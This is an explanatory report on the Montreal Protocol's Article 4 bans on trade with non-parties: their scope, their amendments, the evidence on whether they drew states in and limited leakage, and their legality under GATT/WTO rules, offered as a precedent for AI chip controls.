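# The Montreal Protocol's trade bans on non-parties as a precedent for AI chip controls

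## What Article 4 bans and how it works

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which states agreed to cut, and later to end, production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. Article 4 bans parties, the states that have joined, from trading those chemicals with non-parties.

CFCs are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and very stable. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and electronics firms used them as solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, showed that CFCs are stable enough to survive the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner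 layer means more skin cancer and cataracts, and more damage to crops and marine life.

Talks on limiting CFCs began in 1981 and went slowly. They gained force after the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence in 1985 of a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The treaty that followed covered five CFCs and three halons (chemicals that put out fires). Parties had to cut CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998 and freeze halons from 1993. Article 5 countries, meaning developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of these substances per person a year, got ten extra years. At later meetings, the parties turned the cuts into full phase-outs and added more chemicals.

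A treaty like the Montreal Protocol is fragile while some states remain outside it. No country can be excluded from the benefit of an intact ozone layer, so a government can free ride by staying out and letting others pay for the substitutes. Factories can also open or expand in countries outside the treaty and sell the chemicals, or refrigerators that use them, back to the countries that cut. This is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. Enough of it would cancel the members' cuts, because a kilogram of CFC does the same harm wherever it escapes. Article 4 addresses both problems by making trade depend on membership. This gives the Protocol some features of a club, a group of states that gives its members a benefit it withholds from outsiders, in this case access to members' markets and supplies.

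Writers on AI governance look to this case because some proposals for an AI treaty would deny AI chips, the processors specialised for training or running AI models, to states that do not join. Governments already restrict these chips through export controls, which are national rules that forbid firms from sending a good to certain destinations or buyers, or require a licence to do so. Article 4 is an example of a treaty that ties a similar restriction to membership.

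### The chemicals, and the products that contain them

Article 4 originally required each party to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 4*, original text). The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, so the import ban on the main CFCs and halons began on 1 January 1990. A ban on exports to non-parties followed on 1 January 1993. The amended text applies both bans to each group of chemicals that the parties added later (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 4*, current text).

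| Substances | Import ban begins | Export ban begins |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| Hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs) | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide and fumigant | Within a year of the 1997 amendment's entry into force | Within a year of the 1997 amendment's entry into force |
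| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |

These bans alone would have left a wide gap for products containing CFCs. The 1987 definition of a controlled substance, in EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, excludes any chemical inside a manufactured product unless the product is only a container for storing or carrying it. The definition therefore covered CFC in a drum but not in a refrigerator's pipes. A non-party could have built refrigerators with cheap CFCs and sold them to countries that had given CFCs up.

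Paragraph 3 closes the gap with a list of goods that parties may not import from non-parties. The parties adopted the list, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex D*, at Nairobi in June 1991. It has six categories: air conditioning units for cars and trucks; refrigerators, freezers and other cooling or heat-pump equipment; aerosols, except medical ones; portable fire extinguishers; insulation boards, panels and pipe covers; and pre-polymers. Personal and household effects are exempt. Paragraph 3 does not ban exports of the listed goods to non-parties.

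Parties had until 27 May 1993 to put the Annex D import ban in place. The annex became effective on 27 May 1992, according to a British treaty record, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), and paragraph 3 allows parties one year from that date. The OECD's review is inconsistent on the timing. Its summary box dates the ban from May 1992, while its main text correctly states that the annex entered into force that month and that parties had a further year to act.

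The same record shows that a party could decline the ban, since paragraph 3 binds only parties that have not objected to the list. Singapore told the United Nations that it was still studying whether the controls were feasible. For the time being, it approved only the intention to ban aerosols and cooling equipment, excluding domestic refrigerators and freezers. A state could therefore be a full party to the Protocol and still buy CFC refrigerators from non-parties.

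The parties never wrote similar lists for the chemicals they added later. According to the OECD, they decided the lists weren't worth the effort because those chemicals were due to be phased out before any product ban could start, and the main producers had already joined the Protocol.

### Goods made with CFCs, and the means of making them

Paragraph 4 covered goods made with CFCs but not containing them. At the time, these ranged widely, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The 1987 text did not ban these goods, but it required the parties to decide within five years whether a ban was feasible.

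In 1993 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the treaty's expert body on substitutes and costs, examined the question. According to the OECD, the panel found that laboratories could detect residues of the chemicals in some products, but at great expense. Other products, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvent, contained no residues to detect. Each item had taken very little of the chemical to make, and the panel concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* records the parties' agreement that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and their request that the panel review the matter regularly. In 1997 the OECD thought a revival of the idea was possible but unlikely.

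The finding was a judgement about costs and benefits, so it might not hold for a different good. In practice, the ban reached roughly as far as inspectors could tell a forbidden shipment from a permitted one. Methyl bromide later raised the same difficulty. Farm produce may carry faint residues from a fumigated warehouse or ship, but this would be very hard to verify, so when the parties brought methyl bromide under Article 4 in 1997, they left out its products.

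Paragraphs 5 to 7 cover the means of production in much softer language, which is surprising given the negotiators' concern about factories moving abroad. Under the 1987 text, parties were to "discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for producing or using controlled substances. The current text adds "to the fullest practicable extent" but still does not ban these exports. Paragraph 6 is firmer but covers only public support. Governments must not provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recovering, recycling or destroying them, and technology for developing substitutes. A private firm could therefore lawfully sell a CFC plant to a non-party if it received no new export credit and its government had made some effort to dissuade it.

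### From an accounting rule to an export ban

The export ban in its present form is younger than the treaty. The 1987 text barred only Article 5 countries from exporting controlled substances to non-parties. Every other party faced an accounting rule instead, which sits in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* and depends on how the Protocol measures consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

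Each party multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential, then adds up the results. A tonne of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8, therefore counts for less than a tonne of CFC-11, with a potential of 1. The total has to stay under the party's limit. From 1 January 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties from this total.

Suppose a party has a consumption limit of 75 units. It produces 100, imports 10 and exports 40, of which 20 go to other parties and 20 to a non-party.

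- With all exports subtracted, its consumption is 100 + 10 − 40 = 70, which is within the limit.
- With only the exports to parties subtracted, its consumption is 100 + 10 − 20 = 90, which is 15 over.

A country that uses 70 units and sells another 20 to a non-party now has to account for all 90. It could bring the figure back to 70 by ending the sale and producing 20 units less. If the customer joined the Protocol, the figure would also return to 70, and the country could keep the sale. The OECD describes the rule as a way to get exporting countries to persuade their customers to join.

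The text does not make clear why Article 5 countries got a flat ban while richer producers got a bookkeeping penalty. A plausible reason is that the penalty works only on a country already constrained by its limit, and the phase-out schedule would not constrain Article 5 countries for another ten years. Without a ban, they could have become the suppliers to all non-parties.

The London Amendment of 1990 removed the distinction for the main CFCs and halons and barred all parties from exporting them to non-parties. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, less than five months before the milder 1987 export rules were due to start. The 1987 rules therefore never applied on their own to parties that had ratified the amendment by the time those rules started. The accounting rule, however, is still in the Ozone Secretariat's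 *Article 3*.

### Two clauses that make the ban conditional

Paragraph 8 lets a meeting of the parties permit trade with a non-party if the meeting finds that the state complies fully with the treaty's control measures and with Article 4 itself, and if the state has submitted data to prove its compliance. To comply with Article 4, the state must also refuse to trade with other non-parties, which could otherwise trade with parties through that state. The 1987 exemption covered only imports, but the amended version also covers exports. The exemption is also relevant to whether the ban is lawful under world trade rules.

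Colombia used the clause early. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* exempted it starting on 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for it. The parties noted that Colombia was in full compliance and had submitted its data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later cases, including Belgium, Poland and Portugal, then Tajikistan, and then a group of seven that included Kenya and Ecuador.

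Most of these countries had long since joined the Protocol, but they needed an exemption because they had not yet ratified the Beijing Amendment of 1999. Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. The 1987 text had no such clause, but the parties needed one as they extended the treaty to more chemicals. When they tighten the schedule for a listed chemical, the change binds all of them, but to add a chemical they have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

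In 1997 the OECD counted 163 states that had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 that had ratified the London Amendment and 72 that had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. So 47 states were parties for the main CFCs but non-parties for carbon tetrachloride, and 91 were non-parties for HBFCs. A government that accepted only the easy terms of 1987 could not keep its access to trade in everything the treaty later controlled.

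A member that breaks the rules remains a party. In 1997 the parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system for controlled substances. They did agree to a narrower measure that bars a party still producing a chemical after its phase-out date from exporting used or recycled stocks of it.

### Hydrofluorocarbons and the ban due in 2033

For the older chemicals, there are no non-parties left for Article 4 to apply to. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* notes that the Protocol reached universal ratification in 2009 and its first four amendments did so in 2014, after which the rules on non-parties mattered less for a time. They matter again because of the Kigali Amendment, which the parties adopted in October 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced CFCs in many uses and do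 not harm the ozone layer, but are powerful greenhouse gases.

The Kigali Amendment adds HFCs to the import and export bans. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the changes to Article 4 take effect on 1 January 2033, provided that at least 70 parties have ratified. The rest of the amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. The official treaty record, the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019), gives the same two dates. Non-parties have more than sixteen years between the amendment's adoption and its trade bans, compared with a little over two years between the signing of the original treaty in 1987 and its first import ban. The amendment gives no reason for choosing 2033, but that is one year after the slowest group of developing countries has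 to make its first actual cut, so the trade bans will begin only once every group of parties is reducing its own use.

Ratification is well past the threshold of 70. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) counted 175 ratifications in October 2026, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report of 18 November, put the figure at 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties. The 22 that have not ratified include Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Qatar, Algeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Parties to the amendment will have to stop trading HFCs with any of these countries that have neither ratified by 2033 nor obtained an exemption under paragraph 8.

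The new ban is also narrower than the one on CFCs. The Kigali Amendment adds nothing to paragraphs 3 and 4, so there will be no list of products, and air conditioners that contain HFCs can still be traded freely between parties and non-parties. Until 2033, the only rule discouraging trade in the gases themselves with non-parties is the accounting rule in Article 3, which now extends to HFCs. Paragraph 9 defines non-party status separately for each substance, but only for the purposes of Article 4. Article 3 has no such definition, so it is arguable whether a country that has joined the Protocol but not ratified Kigali counts as a non-party under the accounting rule.

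## Did the trade bans bring countries in and limit leakage?

By 1997 only 24 states, with a combined population of about 120 million, remained outside the Protocol. The OECD found no significant producer or consumer of the controlled chemicals among them. It is harder to tell how much the trade bans contributed to this, because richer parties also paid developing countries to comply and substitutes for CFCs turned out cheaper than most firms had expected.

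### Why a ban can tip countries into joining

The economist Scott Barrett (1999) places the ozone layer among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A trade ban changes these incentives because an outsider loses more of its trading partners as more countries join. The Inside Climate News article *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws on Barrett's views, describes the result as a tipping point, with the market open to non-members shrinking as the Protocol grew until countries had little choice but to join.

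In an invented example, ten equal countries trade with one another. A country that joins the treaty loses 6 and gains 1 from extra ozone protection. Its cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals also give 1 to each of the other nine, so they are worth 10 to the world, but a self-interested government counts only its own share. When the ban breaks a trading link, the countries at both ends each lose 1. When a country decides whether to join, k of the other nine have already joined.

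- If the country joins, it pays 6, gains 1 and loses its links with the 9 − k countries still outside. Its total is −6 + 1 − (9 − k) = k − 14.
- If it stays out, it loses its links with the k members. Its total is −k.

Joining therefore beats staying out by (k − 14) − (−k) = 2k − 14, so a country joins only when k exceeds 7. Paying each joiner 4 raises the difference to 2k − 10 and lowers the tipping point to 5. The table shows the advantage of joining under each arrangement.

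| Others already in | No ban, no payment | Payment only | Ban only | Ban and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −1 | −14 | −10 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 7 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | −5 | −1 | 4 | 8 |

No country joins without a ban or a payment. A payment alone isn't enough either, because each country would still lose 1 by joining. A ban can keep all ten countries in the treaty, but it makes joining harder for the first country, which has to cut off trade with the other nine. A treaty with a ban could therefore get stuck at zero members as easily as at ten.

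One remedy is a rule that the treaty binds no state until enough have ratified it. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of statistical research on why states ratify environmental treaties, describes a study of 55 agreements. In that study, agreements with such thresholds attracted more ratifications.

Real countries are not equal, so the ban affects some less than others. If a country has a large home market and loses only 0.5 from each broken link, its advantage from joining is k − 9.5. This is negative even when all nine others are in, so the ban alone never gets it to join. With the payment of 4, the advantage becomes k − 5.5, and the country joins once six others have.

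The example also assumes that members stop trading with outsiders, even though they lose trade too. With five countries in and five out, each member gives up 5, but with nine in and one out, each member gives up only 1 while the outsider loses 9. Members therefore lose the most from carrying out the threat in the early stages, when the treaty most needs new members. If a government expects the members to keep trading, the columns without a ban apply and it has no reason to join. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

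The Protocol's threat was probably easier to believe than most. The bans covered a narrow range of goods, so members had little trade to lose, and firms that had given up CFCs had an interest in keeping out cheaper goods from competitors that had not. A threat to ban something members badly wanted to buy or sell would be less convincing. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled an embargo in a world of two groups of countries that differed in fuel demand and environmental damage. The embargo held together a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed under some parameter values, but was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive under others.

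### South Korea, India and China

South Korea, which acceded in 1992, is the OECD's leading example of a country that joined because of the trade provisions. Its growing CFC industry met 36 per cent of domestic consumption in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thought the country could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching to substitutes also far exceeded the aid Korea could expect. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to its main markets, the United States and Europe.

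The threat to Korea's electronics exports, however, came from the clause on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993, the year after Korea joined, the parties decided not to turn that clause into a ban. If Korea joined to protect those exports, it was responding to a ban that was never imposed. This suggests that uncertainty about future market access can influence a government, but it is little evidence of the effect of the bans that did come into force.

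The bans were much less successful with India and China. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the parties met in London in 1990. India and China, which together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. They still consumed few CFCs per person, but many millions of their citizens were becoming able to afford refrigerators and air conditioners, and the resulting growth in CFC use could have outweighed the cuts made elsewhere. Both countries had home markets large enough to support their own CFC industries, like the country in the example that loses only 0.5 per broken link.

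The parties responded at the London meeting by creating the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in Article 5 countries. It began with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. The parties later agreed a further $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. Membership grew rapidly after the London meeting.

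According to the OECD, the money also encouraged some countries to acquire CFC production capacity quickly, since a larger industry qualified for more compensation.

In 1997 the OECD concluded that it was impossible to separate the effects of the ban, the Fund and the other inducements. But it suggested that the Fund first brought in India and China, which gave the treaty a critical mass, and that the trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for almost every other country. That sequence fits the model well, but it is a single case, and other explanations fit it too.

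### Other reasons to join

South Korea had reasons to join besides the ban, and the OECD lists several that applied to other countries too. Governments had a common interest in the ozone layer, and public concern about it had risen sharply. Article 5 countries got extra time and technical help. The accounting rule for exports to non-parties gave exporting countries a reason to press their customers to join. Large multinational companies had also made clear they were abandoning CFCs, so a country that stayed out risked being left with an obsolete industry.

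The ten-year grace period is an ambiguous case. It made joining easier, but the OECD judged that it was clearly not enough to attract most developing countries, even together with the trade ban. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, treats the grace period as a source of instability in the agreement and argues that developing countries could have bargained harder over payments.

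Cheap substitutes are probably the most serious rival explanation, since a treaty that costs little to obey needs little enforcement. Many American industries switched from CFCs faster and at lower cost than forecast, after arguing that no affordable alternatives existed. The electronics firm Texas Instruments cut its cleaning costs by over $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, had announced in October 1986, almost a year before the treaty was signed, that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given suitable incentives.

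Some firms wanted the controls. According to Balsillie Papers' *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, several companies, including major American ones, were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in spreading their use worldwide.

China's refrigerator trade shows how hard it is to tell market pressure from legal pressure. The country's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. The OECD says this helped persuade China to bring its phase-out forward by five years. But parties did not have to ban CFC refrigerators from non-parties until May 1993, so the ban itself cannot have caused the fall. Customers may have been turning away from CFCs anyway, or importers may have been preparing for the ban.

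The treaty helped produce the cheap substitutes that explain some of the accessions. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, a working paper on the ozone treaty, presents evidence that the Protocol increased scientific research and invention on alternatives to the controlled chemicals. DuPont's condition about incentives also supports this.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the Protocol had a real effect. Some economists have doubted that it changed much, on the theory that countries only agree in a voluntary treaty to what they would have done alone. Swanson and Mason's result is for the whole treaty, including the Fund and the schedules of cuts, not for the trade ban alone.

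### What the statistics show

The most direct statistical test uses the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled a treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. One country's accession can make joining more attractive to others, as under a trade ban, or less attractive, as when they can free ride. Wagner used the ratification dates to estimate which effect was stronger and by how much, then ran simulations to explore what had produced it.

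Countries encouraged one another to join the Montreal Protocol by joining it themselves. Bellelli and colleagues report Wagner's estimate that this encouragement shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days. They also report that trade relationships account for an 11 per cent reduction. Economic dependence and trade had the strongest effect of the three mechanisms that Wagner considered. The other two were fairness, and reputation together with links to other issues.

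These figures give the tipping model real but modest support. They concern how quickly countries ratified, and since every country eventually did, the dates cannot show which countries would have stayed out for good without a ban. An effect of trade relationships is also not the same as an effect of Article 4, because countries that trade heavily with members also buy their technology, meet their product standards and listen to their diplomats. Bellelli and colleagues think that trade probably mattered more for this treaty than for others because of the ban. That is plausible, but Wagner's estimate does not isolate the ban's effect.

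Neumayer compared six treaties across 175 countries, in a study described by Bellelli and colleagues. A country's level of imports and exports helped to predict ratification only for the three treaties that restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, and CITES, which covers endangered species. It made no significant difference for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms or the Convention on Biological Diversity. One would expect this pattern if trade restrictions draw in countries that depend on trade, but six treaties is a small sample, and the treaties differ in many other ways.

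The same survey also cites a study that found only weak incentives to free ride on the Montreal Protocol, which would leave less free riding for a ban to prevent. Other studies it cites, using large samples of treaties, found that financial or technical assistance made ratification more likely, as the experience of India and China would suggest.

Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, fitted a model to ratification dates from 1980 to 2020, allowing countries to leave treaties as well as join them. In their simulations, mechanisms that make membership more attractive as it grows can speed up the formation of a global agreement. A trade ban is one of several such mechanisms. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalised trade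 ratified the Protocol's amendments faster. This is an association, and it concerns opening trade with partners more than restricting it with outsiders.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a much broader review that Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The review covered 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and found that only treaties about trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. This is not evidence for Article 4, because the finding concerns treaties whose purpose is to regulate trade or finance and doesn't show that adding a trade ban makes an environmental treaty work better.

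The team also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results. These included financial sanctions on countries and expulsion from treaty bodies. A ban on trade with states that never joined is a different instrument, so applying the finding to it would require further evidence.

### Leakage to outsiders, and leakage among members

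By 1997, observers had documented very few cases of firms moving CFC production to escape the treaty. The OECD took this as a sign that the trade bans and other efforts to widen membership had succeeded. Once nearly every state had joined, firms had almost nowhere outside the treaty to go. The evidence is thin, because some moves may have gone undocumented and nobody knows how many factories would have moved without the bans.

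Consumption did grow in many developing countries, but this happened inside the treaty and was lawful. Developing countries did not have to freeze their consumption of CFCs until 1999. The OECD's figures for CFCs and halons, in tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential, include these:

| | 1986 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 343,000 | 39,700 |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 |
| Russia | 129,000 | 32,600 (1993) |
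| China | 46,600 | 90,900 |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 |

Consumption rose in eight of the twenty countries and regions that the OECD listed. The increases total about 59,000 tonnes, roughly a fifth of the European Union's cut alone. Much of that growth would presumably have happened anyway as incomes rose, so 59,000 tonnes is a generous upper estimate of leakage to those eight countries.

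Smuggling was a more serious problem. The OECD cites an estimate that 20,000 tonnes of CFCs were smuggled each year, about half of the European Union's reported consumption in 1994. By one account, CFCs were for a time second only to cocaine in street value in Miami. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries still needed CFCs to refill them, and smuggled CFCs cost less than the substitutes.

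Smugglers could hide their cargoes within lawful trade. Rich countries could still make CFCs for developing countries' basic needs, and the Protocol's limits did not apply to recycled chemicals. A trader could label new CFCs as recycled, or declare a shipment to be in transit and then sell it in the country it was supposed to pass through. Article 4 did not prevent this, because most countries on these routes were parties. The OECD blamed the two-speed phase-out for part of the problem, so the extra time that made the treaty acceptable to developing countries also helped smugglers hide their shipments. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the chemicals, including trade among themselves.

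Russia was a different problem because it was a large producer that was a party and did not comply. It missed its obligations in 1996, and the parties expected it to do so again in 1997. Their procedure for such cases relies on cooperation. Its drafters worried that a country treated like a defendant would become defensive, which would harm the ozone layer. A committee of ten parties investigates and makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties can then offer help or issue a caution. One of the drafters thought the meeting could arguably suspend a party as well.

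The parties therefore recommended international aid for Russia, in particular from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that could support former communist countries ineligible for the Multilateral Fund. From July 1996, Russia limited its exports of the chemicals to Article 5 parties and members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the grouping of former Soviet republics. This reduced the market for its surplus but depended on Russia's cooperation, because the ban on trade with non-parties did not apply to a country that had ratified.

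A later breach involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Developing countries were due to end CFC production by 2010, but in the following years atmospheric measurements showed that CFC-11 emissions were rising. Lundberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rigby and colleagues that traced a rise to China. China had been a party since the 1990s, so Article 4 gave other parties no grounds to cut off its trade.

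## Are bans on non-parties lawful under GATT and WTO rules?

World trade law normally forbids the trade bans that Article 4 requires. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered since 1995. Its members promise to treat one another's goods alike and not to ban trade in them. Article 4 is lawful only if it fits one of GATT's exceptions, and no tribunal has ruled whether it does.

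### The rules that Article 4 appears to break

Under Article I of GATT, a member that gives an advantage to a product coming from or going to any country must immediately give the same advantage to like products coming from or going to every other member. Article XI forbids bans and quotas on imports and exports, and allows only duties, taxes and other charges. If a government does limit quantities, Article XIII requires it to apply the limits to all countries alike.

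Suppose two WTO members export the same ozone-depleting chemical to Germany, but only one has ratified the amendment that covers it. German customs admits the shipment from the country that ratified and turns the other away. The excluded country can complain of unequal treatment under Article I of GATT and of an import ban under Article XI. The OECD worked through a similar example and concluded that the ban's legality would depend on GATT's exceptions.

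Article 4 restricts trade with non-parties, but the Protocol cannot override their GATT rights, because a treaty cannot take rights away from a state that has not accepted it. In 1996 WTO members suggested that two parties to an environmental treaty should first try the treaty's own procedure for settling disputes over its trade measures. A non-party can't use that procedure, so it would probably take its dispute to the WTO.

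### Health, natural resources and the opening clause

Article XX of the GATT, the general exceptions, excuses measures that serve certain listed aims. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in a 1996 case on American petrol standards that a measure must first fit one of the paragraphs listing these aims and then satisfy the article's opening clause.

Article XX(b) of GATT covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Panels weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. They then ask whether the government could reasonably have used something less restrictive. Preventing skin cancer is plainly important enough. The ban's contribution is harder to prove, because little evidence separates its effect from that of the Multilateral Fund.

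A complainant could also argue that paying countries to join would have restricted trade less. But the parties were already doing that. In a 2007 case on Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body held that the other measures in a comprehensive policy complement an import ban rather than serve as alternatives to it.

Paragraph (g) covers measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, a looser test than necessity. The government must also restrict domestic production or consumption. The Protocol meets this condition, and the ozone layer plausibly counts as an exhaustible resource, since the panel in the petrol case accepted clean air as one.

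The opening clause forbids disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The paragraph 8 exemption for compliant non-parties matters here because a country that has made the same cuts as the parties is arguably in the same condition as they are, and banning its trade merely because it hadn't signed would be hard to justify.

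In February 1987, seven months before the Montreal Protocol was signed, the negotiators' sub-group on trade met in Vienna to consider whether the planned trade measures were compatible with GATT. According to UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues* (1987), the sub-group provisionally concluded that paragraph (b) of GATT's Article XX, and possibly paragraph (g), would permit discrimination against non-parties if the parties clearly showed that it was not arbitrary or unjustifiable. Several experts thought there would be no discrimination at all if the ban exempted non-parties that could show full compliance with the Protocol.

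The sub-group also cited precedents in the treaty on trade in endangered species and in a resolution on exporting waste for dumping at sea. It left exports to non-parties for further discussion, and its draft still had the exemption in square brackets, which negotiators usually put around text they have not agreed on. Its opinion is useful evidence of what the drafters intended, but they were judging their own treaty and could not bind a GATT panel.

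### Why nobody has sued, and what the animal cases imply

By 1997 no government had challenged Article 4, according to the OECD, and none appears to have done so since. The OECD thought governments were reluctant to question a treaty that so many of them had signed. In addition, most states with a reason to complain joined the treaty or could seek an exemption. The lack of a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the ban is lawful.

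Governments cite the health exception when they report their ozone rules to the WTO. Taiwan cites paragraph (b) for its import prohibition in the WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)*, and Hong Kong cites it for a ban on trade with non-parties in the WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.8)*. Hong Kong extended its ban to HFCs in December 2025. If it counts states that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment as non-parties, it is acting seven years before the treaty requires it to. Several WTO members, including Qatar and Ukraine, have not ratified the amendment, so a dispute over HFCs is possible.

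The closest rulings concern trade bans meant to protect animals. In 1991 a GATT panel heard Mexico's complaint against an American ban on tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins. It found that Article XX did not cover measures to protect animals outside the importing country's jurisdiction, and that the United States had not shown that it had exhausted other options, such as negotiating an agreement. In 1994 a second panel reviewing the same law dropped the strict territorial limit but rejected bans that work only by forcing other countries to change their policies. GATT's members adopted neither report, so neither was binding.

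That reasoning would have made Article 4 harder to defend, because the article is partly meant to change other governments' policies. But CFCs released abroad harm people in the importing country too, and the ban directly stops trade that could let production move abroad.

The Appellate Body was more accommodating in the 1998 Shrimp-Turtle case. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to protect sea turtles as American rules did. The Appellate Body accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource, but the ban failed under the opening clause. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught with the approved equipment, and negotiated seriously with some countries but not with those that complained.

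The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and made serious efforts to negotiate. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, although the United States had not yet reached an agreement with the complainant. A unilateral ban can therefore be lawful if the government judges other countries by results and negotiates in good faith. Article 4 is easier to defend, since its parties negotiated a treaty open to every state and agreed to exempt non-parties that comply. But neither ruling makes a treaty-based ban automatically lawful.

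### Taiwan, which could not join

Taiwan was the hardest case for this defence because it could not become a party. The Protocol admits states, and most governments, including Britain's, did not recognise Taiwan as one. GATT also admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan was applying to join on that basis, so it might soon have a right to equal treatment from countries that the Protocol required to ban trade with it.

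Article 4 refers to "any State not party", which left it unclear whether the ban applied to Taiwan. Taiwan was outside the treaty, but on a literal reading the ban did not cover it because it was not a state. The European Commission held that the ban applied, relying on a European regulation that said "non-Parties". British officials had commercial reasons to prefer the literal reading. Hong Kong, then a British territory, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned production facilities there.

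At the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, Britain looked for a way to apply the Protocol to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. Taiwan then raised the issue in a public statement, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office thought this had ended any chance of China agreeing in the foreseeable future. Non-parties that complied with the Protocol had until 31 March 1993 to claim an exemption, according to the British government's Global Atmosphere Division (1993), but the parties had not agreed on how to treat Taiwan.

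Ian Fletcher, an official at Britain's trade department, warned in January 1993 that banning trade with Taiwan if it had brought its CFC policy into line would be "gratuitous (and thus probably GATT-illegal)". He preferred the literal reading, with the option of firmer measures if Taiwan did not comply. Jill Barrett, a Foreign Office legal adviser, considered that reading legitimate but not fully in keeping with the Protocol's environmental aims. She also warned that under the Commission's reading, the ban might be impossible to lift if the parties couldn't agree on a solution.

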